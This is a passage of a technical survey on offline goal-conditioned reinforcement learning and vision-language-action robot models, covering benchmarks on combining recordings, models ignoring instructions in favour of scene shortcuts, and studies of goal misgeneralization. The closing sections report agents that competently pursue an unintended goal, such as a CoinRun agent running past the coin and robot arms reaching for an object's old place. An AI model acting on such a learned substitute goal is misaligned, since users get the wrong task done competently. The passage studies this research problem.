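| Method | Large, navigate | Large, stitch | Giant, navigate | Giant, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
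| GCIQL | 34 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| CRL (Monte Carlo) | 83 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| HIQL | 91 | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| CGCIVL (cautious values) | 91 | 79 | 73 | 36 |
| GAS (graph search) | 93 | 96 | 78 | 88 |
| BGP (graph search) | 90 | 93 | 88 | 88 |

CRL, which stitched well in Few-to-Many, fell from 83% to 11% in the large maze when trained only on fragments. GCIQL and HIQL, which use temporal-difference learning, also did worse, and neither got above 2% in the giant maze. Only the two graph methods continued to perform well. BGP, Bae and colleagues' own method, picks out a set of landmark states, searches for the best route between them and gives the policy one landmark at a time as its goal. This breaks an unfamiliar pair of start and goal into a series of familiar pairs. The robot at A1 would first receive the goal A2 and, once there, the goal A3, and the log contains both pairs. A goal-conditioned imitator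 could in principle follow such a list of landmarks too.

A plan that joins recordings can also depend on outcomes that happened by chance. In one OGBench maze, two entrances each teleport the agent to one of three places at random, and one of these can be a dead end. A planner that treats every recorded jump as a reliable connection uses the teleporter as a shortcut, with a success rate of around 33%. BGP avoids this by checking everywhere a landmark can lead before planning a route through it. On the stitch data for this maze, BGP succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 39% for GAS.

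### Would a more expressive policy help?

A simple imitator may fail partly because it averages over different recorded actions. Flow-based policies, which refine random noise into an action, avoid this. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) tests a baseline called FBC, which appears to be behaviour cloning with such a policy, on five of OGBench's hardest tasks. FBC scored 1% on one task and 0% on the other four, although the datasets held between 100 million and a billion steps. Greater expressiveness helps a network fit the recordings but adds no information about how to combine them.

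In the same comparison, a Monte Carlo value method averaged 33% and ordinary temporal-difference learning 11%. On the giant maze with a humanoid robot, the Monte Carlo method scored 79% and temporal-difference learning 3%. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses one-step updates, which must carry information back over thousands of steps, and errors build up on the way. So in the offline setting too, a value function can be useful over long distances without temporal-difference learning.

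Jeon and Lee's own method, DCRL, averaged 64%. It repeatedly splits each recording in half, learns the values of short segments first, and multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A separate part of the training passes values between recordings. Removing that part lowered the average on ten other OGBench tasks from 68% to 45%, so joining recordings accounted for a substantial share of the performance, but not all of it.

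### Asking for the best available chance

Another approach keeps the sequence model and gives it a better target. Lei and colleagues call theirs *Q-conditioned maximization*. Here $Q(s,a,g)$ is the probability of reaching goal $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$, with later arrivals counting for less. Their method, GCReinSL, works as follows:

1. Train a generative network to estimate $Q$ from the states that followed each action in the recordings.
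2. Train the policy to predict the recorded action from the state, the goal and this $Q$.
3. Train an extra output $\hat Q$ to predict the highest $Q$ available for a given state and goal.
4. At run time, compute $\hat Q$ and feed it to the policy as an additional target.

The third step uses *expectile regression*, which penalises guesses that are too low more than guesses that are too high. With $\Delta = Q - \hat Q$, the loss is

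$$\big|\,m - \mathbb{1}(\Delta < 0)\,\big|\;\Delta^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\Delta<0)$ is 1 if the guess was too high and 0 otherwise. Suppose two equally common actions have values of 0.6 and 0.1. With $m = 0.5$, the best guess is their average, 0.35. With $m = 0.9$, it is 0.55, close to the better action. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the data, though, the guess with $m = 0.9$ falls back to 0.35. Liu and colleagues' lookup of the highest recorded return-to-go had the same difficulty with rare good recordings.

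On Ghugare and colleagues' rebuilt mazes, GCReinSL improved both the Decision Transformer and the small network in every case and outperformed temporal data augmentation. This is good evidence that it helps with missing pairs, but the theory doesn't explain why. Lei and colleagues illustrate the method with two recordings that cross, much like the five-state example, and put the probability that the correct first move leads to the goal at 1/2, which is the rate for the goal-free imitator. But the estimator trains on what happened within each recording, and no recording connects this start with this goal, so with a perfect fit it would put the probability at 0. Their theorem shows only that $\hat Q$ approaches the highest value of any recorded action. The stitching must therefore come from the network giving similar estimates to similar states, as in Bortkiewicz and colleagues' Monte Carlo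 agents.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *QHyer*, arguing that return-to-go is a particularly poor target when the only reward comes at the goal. A state on the way to the goal has a return-to-go of 1 in a recording that succeeded and 0 in one that failed, even if the failure came much later. In a medium-sized AntMaze dataset, return-to-go distinguished better from worse choices for only 25% of the recorded states and actions. Their estimate of $Q$ did so for 92%, including good stretches of failed recordings.

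QHyer replaces the return token with $Q$. It estimates $Q$ with a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network that converts a complicated distribution into a bell curve so that exact probabilities are easy to compute. It also adds Mamba, a second path alongside attention that keeps a running summary of the history and learns how quickly to discard old information. This path retained about 12 steps of history on recordings with smooth, connected movements, but only about three on recordings with independent random noise at each step.

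The new target and the new architecture both contributed to QHyer's performance. On a task with one cube and noisy recordings, plain goal-conditioned imitation had scored 8% in Choi and colleagues' comparison. A version of QHyer with the $Q$ target but only attention scored 60%, and the full model scored 95%. With three cubes, the full model scored 14%, compared with 42% for CoGHP.

On the six original AntMaze datasets, where the maximum total is about 600, the Decision Transformer scored 126, GCReinSL 316 and QHyer 483. The value-based method IQL scored 432 in the comparison with GCReinSL and 378 in the one with QHyer. Sequence models have caught up with a strong value-based method on this benchmark. But Ghugare and colleagues found that the training data for these mazes contains most of the test start-goal pairs. The scores show that $Q$ is a much better target than return-to-go for distant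 rewards, but they are weaker evidence about starts and goals that never occur together.

### Goals that appear in no recording

A3 is at least a familiar goal, but B3 appears in no recording, so the network has to generalise from other goals. At B2, recordings turn left for goals in column A and right for goals in column C, and column B lies halfway between. If the action is a steering angle, a smooth network may output the average, straight ahead. This is correct for B3, although it was a mistake when the goal was the charger. If the network instead assigns probabilities to four separate moves, it will probably split them between left and right, because no recording goes up from B2. With the same log, success on an unseen goal can therefore depend on how the network represents actions.

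Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, studied such goals with 17 tasks outside the training distribution and nine within it. Weighted imitation, which gives better recorded actions more influence, generalised better than pessimistic offline reinforcement learning, which keeps value estimates low for anything the data don't support. One plausible reason is that the data don't support an unseen goal, so pessimism can lower the estimates for good and bad actions alike, while with imitation the network can still extend the pattern from nearby goals. They combined their findings in a method called GOAT, which beat earlier methods by a large margin on these tasks.

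Pessimism seems to have the opposite effect when the goal is familiar and only its pairing with the start is new. CGCIVL, which keeps value estimates low to avoid false connections between recordings, reached 36% on the giant stitch maze, while HIQL reached 2%. The two comparisons used different tasks and different forms of pessimism, so they only suggest that a method's results on new pairs of familiar states are a poor predictor of its results on goals absent from the data.

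## When does the agent ignore its goal and do what the scene suggests?

An agent can fail a request even when its data contain the start, the goal and a complete route between them. For example, if a parcel lay beside the delivery robot only before recorded trips to the shelf, the robot may go to the shelf whenever it starts next to a parcel, even when the user asks for the charger. The parcel is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicted the right action in training and that the model follows instead of the goal.

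### How much an instruction can add

Whether a network learns such a shortcut depends partly on how well the scene predicts the goal. Write $S$ for the scene, $G$ for the goal and $A$ for the action. The *conditional entropy*

$$H(G \mid S) = -\sum_s P(s) \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\log_2 P(g \mid s)$$

is the average uncertainty about the goal, in bits, for someone who sees only the scene. The *conditional mutual information* is the part of this uncertainty that disappears once they also see the action:

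$$I(G; A \mid S) = H(G \mid S) - H(G \mid S, A) \;\le\; H(G \mid S)$$

The inequality holds because the entropy that remains can't be negative. The same quantity equals $H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, G)$. If the training loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action, $H(A \mid S)$ is the lowest average loss a network can reach without the goal, and $H(A \mid S, G)$ is the lowest it can reach with it. The bound therefore limits how much using the goal can reduce the lowest average loss.

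Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this bound to robot data in *LangForce*. People usually record one task many times in a fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is nearly always "open the cabinet" and adds almost no information beyond the scene itself.

Suppose the log contains 100 trips from B1 that start beside a parcel. The table shows how often a robot beside a parcel would go to the charger when asked, depending on where those trips went.

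| Trips to shelf / charger | $H(G \mid S)$ | Obeys, if the network ignores the goal | Obeys, with a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 bits | 10% | 100% |
| 99 / 1 | 0.08 bits | 1% | 100% |
| 100 / 0 | 0 bits | 0% | undefined |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. In the third row, left turns make up 1% of the turns at B2, and the correction for "charger" multiplies this by 1/0.01 = 100. The shortcut is still wrong here, but it adds little to the average loss because the entropy is low. Ignoring the goal adds only 0.08 bits per trip on average, although it adds 6.6 bits on the one trip to the charger. Training may end before the network has corrected such a rare error. In the last row, the shortcut fits the log perfectly, so further training on that log would not remove it.

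For a model that conditions on its history, the same limit applies to the whole episode. Once the robot has turned left, its path reveals the destination, and the instruction adds little information. Even with a 50/50 split, using the instruction saves at most 1 bit over the episode, or an average of 0.005 bits per step if the episode has 200 steps.

*LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance. A robot recording can contain thousands of image-action pairs but usually has only one instruction, and there are often 10 to 100 times as many image tokens as instruction tokens.

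### Models that never received an instruction

To find out how much the instructions matter, Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) with the instructions masked out and compared it with the same model trained normally. They used RoboCasa, which has 24 simulated tabletop tasks in this version, and the four parts of LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. These are the success rates in percent:

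| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

Each scene belongs to one task in the Spatial, Object and Long parts of LIBERO, but several tasks share a scene in LIBERO Goal. There, the agent might have to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, and only the instruction specifies which.

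The first four rows show that instructions were mostly unnecessary in those tests, but a model that receives instructions may still use them even when it could do without them. In LIBERO Goal, the normally trained model must have used its instructions to reach 97.4%. Ordinary imitation training was enough to teach it this because the recordings contained different tasks in the same scene.

Lian and colleagues give more weight to another experiment, in which they trained both versions on real-robot recordings from BridgeData V2 and Fractal and tested them in the SimplerEnv simulator. On the training data, the version without instructions had an error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the normal version. They call these errors comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In the simulator, the version without instructions almost never succeeded, while the normal version succeeded 55.2%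 of the time.

One explanation is that the first version relied on details such as lighting or background, which the simulator doesn't reproduce. But this is again a model that never had instructions, so we can infer little from its failure about how the normal model uses them. The result also seems to conflict with a finding cited in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) that robots can often complete the simulator's standard tasks without an instruction.

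### Training the model to make instructions matter

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, starts from another form of Bayes' rule:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{p(a \mid s)} = \log P(g \mid s, a) - \log P(g \mid s)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction raises the probability of an action, and the right side measures how much seeing the action raises the probability of the instruction. Averaged over the logged data, both equal $I(G;A \mid S)$. The idea is to reward the model for increasing this log-likelihood ratio, so that it can't do well by following the scene alone.

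The model has 64 learned tokens, called queries, that collect information for the part of the network that generates actions. That part receives nothing else from the vision-language model. In training, the model processes each example in two orders:

1. **Image, queries, instruction.** Causal attention prevents the queries from using the instruction, which comes later, so they summarise only the image.
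2. **Image, instruction, queries.** The queries can use both.

The network learns to predict the recorded action from both sets of queries. Errors in the first order do not update the vision-language model, because it would otherwise learn the shortcut. An extra term rewards the model for predicting the instruction better from the image and the first set of queries than from the image alone. The robot needs only the second order at run time, so the method doesn't slow it down.

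The extra term is only loosely related to the formula. The first set of queries depends only on the image and contains no information about which action the operator took. The subtracted part doesn't affect the weights, because Lian and colleagues block its gradient to protect the model's language abilities. The remaining part trains the model to guess the instruction from the scene. No objective can recover information that the log lacks. If the scene fully determines the instruction, $P(g \mid s)$ is 1 and the log-ratio can't rise above zero.

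The method nevertheless improved performance. The table shows success rates in SimplerEnv, including a version that has the queries but not the new training.

| Task | Normal model | With queries only | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 87.5 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| Carrot on plate | 50.0 | 58.3 | 63.8 |
| Green block on yellow block | 29.2 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| Eggplant in basket | 54.2 | 67.9 | 79.2 |
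| Average | 55.2 | 57.5 | 66.5 |

Of the 11.3-point gain, 9 points came with the new training. Some of this could reflect better grasping, since a success rate doesn't separate choosing the right object from handling it well. In a test with a real arm, Lian and colleagues recorded four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, so the robot had to use the instruction to pick the right one. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the normal model in 71. With a block of a colour absent from training, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the normal model in 2.

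Lian and colleagues consider better data a more fundamental solution than their own method, LangForce. They recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, and present LangForce as a way to get more from existing recordings.

### Nonsense instructions and missing objects

Testing directly whether a trained model uses its goal requires changing the instruction or the scene and comparing the behaviour. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIBERO-PRO* with the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the sentence with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot grasped at the place where the bottle usually stood.

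These are individual demonstrations without counts, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. The nonsense test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with no way to decline has to do something, and the task it always performed in that scene is a sensible guess. Grasping at an empty spot is harder to justify, because neither the image nor the instruction supports it. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

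The instruction's wording matters more when the scene allows more than one task. Park and colleagues cite a study in which paraphrasing the instruction could substantially lower success on LIBERO Goal. So a model may ignore its instruction completely in one scene and depend on the exact wording in another.

Lin and colleagues reversed the test by keeping the instruction and changing the image. They trained a small VLA on short movements, such as lowering an object towards a target, and counted how often the arm moved in the instructed direction. Each row covers 100 cases, and random movement would score 50%.

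| Image shown to the model | Moved as instructed |
|---|---|
| The image recorded with the instruction | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| Another image of the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

When the image conflicted with the instruction, the arm went the wrong way about two-thirds of the time. The instruction may still have had some influence, since a model that relied entirely on the image should have been wrong nearly every time. But the unfamiliar combinations of image and instruction could also have made the arm's movements erratic, which would pull every score towards 50%.

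Their remedy is to train the model for a while without images. They cut existing recordings into 33,000 short segments, described the movement in each one, and trained the model to predict the actions from the description and the robot's joint readings. Without images, the model can't infer the goal from the scene, so the limit on how much information the instruction can add rises from $H(G \mid S)$ to the entropy of the goal given only the joint readings. Pretraining on these segments alone led to better results than pretraining on ordinary recordings, and mixing the two was better still. On real-world tasks, the mixture reached an average success rate of 83.3%, 45 points higher than without any pretraining.

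### When a word triggers the wrong movement

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduced BeTTER, a benchmark that combines familiar instructions with familiar layouts in new ways. In a coffee-making task, the robot must grasp whichever of two objects the instruction identifies by position ("top" or "bottom") or colour ("red" or "blue"). Training included every object and location, so the new combinations required no new movements. The table shows how often three VLAs grasped the correct object in these combinations.

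| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

If a model ignored the instruction and always grasped one of the two objects, its success rates for "red" and "blue" would add up to 100%, because every grasp that is wrong for one instruction is right for the other. The sum for π0.5 is 105%, about what we would expect if the colour had no effect, although the model also often stopped early, which complicates the comparison. The sum for Being-H0.5 is 140%, so it made some use of the colour but was biased towards the upper object.

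For GR00T-N1.6 the sum is 10%, which can't happen if a model ignores its instruction. It responded to the colour word almost every time but chose the wrong object. In training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, so the model moved down in the test even though the red object was at the top. The shortcut linked the word to a movement, regardless of where the red object was.

The information bound doesn't detect this kind of failure. GR00T-N1.6's choice between the objects almost always revealed which colour the user had named, so the mutual information between instruction and action was high even though the success rate was 5%. An objective that rewards only this mutual information would give a high score to a model that consistently does the opposite of what the user asks. Correcting the error requires recordings in which the red object is sometimes at the top and sometimes at the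 bottom.

A second BeTTER task shows how a habit learned in training can override an instruction. All recordings of packing a fast-food order began with the burger, followed by either fries or a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, the models still tended to start with the burger. Although the instructions in the recordings varied, the first action was always the same, so $H(A \mid S)$ was zero at that step. Since $I(G;A \mid S)$ can't exceed $H(A \mid S)$ either, using the instruction to predict the first action could not lower the training loss.

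A model can also skip a step because the scene looks as if that step is already done. In the recordings, when one burger remained, the robot had already packed the other and its next step was to pack the fries. When an episode began with only one burger, the models skipped it.

### Instructions about how to act

Park and colleagues tested whether five VLAs could use instructions about how to do a task, such as "Grasp the carrot by its green end," rather than only what to do, such as "Put the carrot on the plate." They collected failed episodes from simulated tasks and had another model watch each one and write a short correction. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections matched what had gone wrong.

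They then reran each failed episode from the same starting position in three ways. A retry kept the original instruction but changed the random seed. The other two runs kept the seed and added either the correction or an inverted version that gave the opposite advice. The table shows how many episodes succeeded in each type of rerun.

| Model | Failed episodes | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
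|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Retrying without advice worked best for every model, but this comparison somewhat favours the retries because they use a new seed, while the runs with advice reuse the seed that failed. Comparing good advice with inverted advice is more informative because the two differ only in content. Good advice did better for four of the five models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Across all episodes, 10.2% succeeded with good advice and 8.2% with inverted advice. If the models use the content of such advice, the effect is small.

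LangForce and InstructVLA were designed to follow instructions more closely, but they did no better here. Park and colleagues also had a second model check on the robot during the task and add an instruction for the next small step each time. This lowered the average success rate from 69.4% to 56.5% for the three general models and from 62.8% to 45.8% for LangForce and InstructVLA.

Park and colleagues suspected that the models hadn't learned to use such advice because each training episode had a single instruction that never changed. They kept the same demonstrations but added descriptions of the movement in each segment. Models trained this way moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for the original models and 50% by chance. Extra training on the original instructions didn't help. This is good evidence that the missing labels, and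 not only the network's design, caused the problem.

However, following directions more often did not consistently raise task success. Robots can recover from many failures in these tasks by retrying, so success is a poor measure of whether they used the directions. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, in which a robot can succeed only by following directions about how to act. Its tasks include taking a specified path around a transparent barrier, grasping a certain part of an object, and placing an object at a certain spot. None of the models did these tasks reliably, including those trained with the new descriptions.

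### Instructions that contradict a habit

The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from π0.7, whose prompt can include subtasks and generated images of the next subgoal. Ai and colleagues gave it two tasks that reverse the usual behaviour in its data. In the recordings of "bussing", or clearing a table, the robot puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate tub. In "Reverse Bussing", it must do the opposite. In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", it must move food from the microwave to the fridge, a direction for which the researchers had collected no data.

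π0.7 made clearly more progress on both tasks than π0.5 and π0.6, but the two scores mean different things. Reverse Bussing gives one point for each of 12 objects that ends up in the container the instruction names. A robot that sorted everything as usual would score zero, so a high score is direct evidence that the instruction changed its behaviour. The fridge task gives four of its six points for opening and closing the two doors, which the usual task also requires. A robot could earn more than half the points there without moving the food in the right direction.

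Another reason the robot overcame its habit on the fridge task is that a separate model turned the instruction into a more specific goal by generating subgoal images. This model had learned from web data as well as robot recordings, and could generate an image of a plate in the fridge even though the robot had never put one there.

In another test, the robot had to find objects on a table from unusual descriptions, such as "the fruit on the largest plate" or the object someone would use to eat soup. All the models did well when the instructions resembled those in the training data. On the unusual instructions, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, and subgoal images improved its performance further.

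Ai and colleagues also tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They ran 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each, including tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 again followed a much larger share of the individual instructions than the two earlier models did.

The paper presents all these results as bar charts without printed values, but its summary gives success rates of 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% for tasks in the training data.

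### What broader data and richer prompts seem to fix

These results fit the information bound fairly well. When one kitchen appears in recordings of many tasks, the network can no longer infer the goal from the scene and has to use the instruction to predict the action. LIBERO Goal produced the same effect on a small scale. Subtask labels help in a similar way. An instruction that changes within an episode, from "pick up the plate" to "open the fridge door", helps the network more than one that stays the same throughout, as Park and colleagues found with their segment descriptions.

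Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that contained the most diverse tasks, and another without a randomly chosen fifth. The first version did much worse on short tasks that the data did not deliberately cover, although both had the same amount of data. This shows that task variety matters independently of the amount of data. It doesn't show that variety made the robot follow instructions more closely, because varied data also teach a robot more ways to handle objects.

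π0.7 also differs from the models in the other tests in several ways at once. It has more varied data, more detailed prompts and an image model to help it, and Ai and colleagues used it without further training on each task. Robots in the benchmark studies often learn from a narrow set of recordings just before the test, and Lian and colleagues think that shortcuts are especially likely at that stage. A company that fine-tuned π0.7 on a hundred recordings of one task in one room could bring the problem back.

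### Who chose the tasks?

Physical Intelligence built π0.7 and also chose the tasks, the wording and the scoring. It took some precautions, such as excluding from the training data all recordings that earlier models made during its generalisation tests. But the two reversed tasks cover only a small sample of the habits in a large dataset, so a user can't infer from a high score on them how often the robot would overcome a habit the company didn't think to test.

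It is also hard to establish that a task is new. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear in their data under another label or as part of another task. To find out how π0.7 could recognize an air fryer, they did what they describe as a lot of searching through the data, and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with some material from a public dataset. Those recordings look quite different from loading a sweet potato, so the robot still had to combine what it had learned in a new way, but it did have related examples in its training data.

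Wording can affect a result as much as the choice of task. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes one of the company's researchers on an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After they refined their explanation of the task for about half an hour, the same model achieved the same goal 95% of the time. That is the rate an expert can reach after some practice, so a new user's initial success rate may be closer to 5%.

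*Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, an independent study by Penn PAL Lab, found similar swings in more than 300 trials of π0, an earlier model in the series. The lab does not consider the trials comprehensive. The robot usually did something sensible, but its success rate on the same task could change dramatically with the phrasing or the camera's viewpoint. We don't know how much of this sensitivity remains in π0.7, because none of the independent studies above tested it. A fair test would fix the tasks and wording in advance, request several different tasks in each scene, and count how often the robot did the one requested.

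## When an agent misses its goal, is it incompetent or aiming at something else?

A robot told to fetch the milk may fail because it drops the carton or because it fetches the butter instead. Both failures lower its success rate equally, but they need different remedies, since more grasping practice won't help a robot that already grasps well but picks the wrong object. Aiming at the wrong goal can also do more harm, because a skilled robot may complete the wrong task, while a clumsy one usually achieves little.

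### Two definitions from 2022

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways that an agent that learns from reward can fail in a situation unlike its training. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. An agent that no longer does anything sensible has instead lost its competence.

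*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any learning system and added the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if it can be quickly tuned for that goal, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. The model's behaviour must also fit some other goal, meaning that it performs that other task well. This definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

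In one example of goal misgeneralization from Shah and colleagues, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When a bot that chose a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. The agent lost competence when its view was turned upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. The stuck agent did less damage because standing still incurred no penalties.

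### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, they moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

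In training, reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all earned the same reward. To distinguish the last two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and passed through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall". Its value function, which learned from the same rewards, was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The agent's policy and value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

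Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Even when trained without those levels, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin seems to have had some influence on its behavior.

### Agent or device?

Whether an agent "appears to optimise" something is a matter of judgement. Langosco and colleagues replaced the judgement with a calculation that compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

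$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

One explanation of the behavior assumes an *agent* that pursues some goal $R$, and the other assumes a *device* $d$ that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. The weights $\eta$ are the plausibility assigned to each goal or device before the behavior is observed. If the reward is low but the agent explanation fits better than the device explanation, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

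Suppose the delivery robot is asked for the charger three times, and each time it goes from B1 through B2 and C2 to the shelf at C3. An agent whose goal is C3 might choose at random, at each step, among the moves that bring it closer. It has two such moves at B1, two at B2 and one at C2, so it makes this trip with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. If all nine squares are equally plausible goals, the three trips have a probability of $1/9 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/576$. A device that chooses every move at random from the four available produces them with probability $(1/4)^9$, or 1 in 262,144. The three trips are therefore about 455 times as probable under the agent explanation as under random movement.

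If the devices are instead fixed sequences of three moves, one of the 64 possible sequences is "up, right, up", so the device explanation gives the trips a probability of 1/64 and beats the agent explanation by 9 to 1. The result therefore depends on which devices we compare with the agent. Starting from a different square would distinguish the two explanations. From A1, the fixed sequence ends at B3, while an agent whose goal is C3 still reaches C3.

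Langosco and colleagues ran their test on a 20-by-20 grid with devices that could detect only the kind of square directly in front of them. The table shows results for four types of path. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent, $-\log p$ | Device, $-\log p$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
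| To the old place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separated directed movement from aimless movement, but the paths came from rules the researchers wrote, not from trained agents. None of the devices could remember a route or a place, so the test would count a strong habit of going to one spot as a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

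### When the goal is an input

Langosco and colleagues' agents each had to learn one goal from reward. The problem has the same cause in agents that receive their goal as an input. "Go to the milk" and "go to where the milk usually stands" fit the same recordings, so the recordings don't distinguish the two goals. The problem can also arise without reward. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fitted both the intended task and "ask a question first".

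Nobody asked the CoinRun agent to run to the right, but when a goal-conditioned agent goes to the wrong destination, that destination is often the right one for another request. A robot that goes to the shelf when asked for the charger is doing what another user might want, so its skills may all be intact and only its choice between them wrong. Researchers can also change the request while keeping the scene the same to find out what determines the choice.

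### Six models and a moved object

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the task succeeded. This measure separates the choice of object from the skill of handling it.

They first switched the positions of the requested object and another object, and kept the instruction the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the requested object in 42.

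This doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place. Zhang and colleagues therefore left a familiar scene unchanged but requested a different object in it, one that had been elsewhere in its own training recordings. The arm could go to the place used in the scene's original task, to where the requested object had been in its own recordings, or to where it was now.

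| Model | Episodes | Place from the scene's task | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene rather than the instruction, the same shortcut that earlier tests with masked and nonsense instructions had revealed. The three π models responded to the instruction by going to where the named object used to be, even though another object now stood there.

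### Two paths from the instruction to the arm

When Zhang and colleagues moved the named object, π0.5 seemed to locate it in the image, yet its arm usually went elsewhere. They measured how strongly the tokens of the object's name attended to the part of the image that showed it. After the move, this attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, but only 0.8 to 1.5 times in the four other models they measured. Those four may have missed the object because they couldn't find it in the image.

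Attention alone doesn't show that the information affects the arm, so they intervened. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action tokens by two paths:

- **Through the image.** Image tokens attend to the instruction, which can mark the patch with the soup as the requested one. The action tokens then attend to the image tokens.
- **Directly.** The action tokens attend to the words of the instruction.

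Masking a path sets its attention weights to zero in every layer. The next table shows the results for 200 episodes per condition with the requested object swapped. It uses a stricter count of reaches, which excludes two tasks where the moved object had landed on another familiar spot. Task success still includes those tasks, so it can exceed the number of reaches.

| Condition | Reached the moved object | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
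|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Path through the image masked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct path masked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both masked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Masking the first path eliminated all 29 reaches, which shows that π0.5 was using what it found in the image. Masking the direct path more than doubled the number of reaches, so that path had been pulling the arm towards the old place.

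In a further test on the orange juice task, Zhang and colleagues gave the action tokens a request for a second object and gave the image tokens no instruction. All 50 first closes landed at that object's old place, compared with 30 when the action tokens also received no instruction. The direct path from the instruction to the action tokens evidently links words to remembered places.

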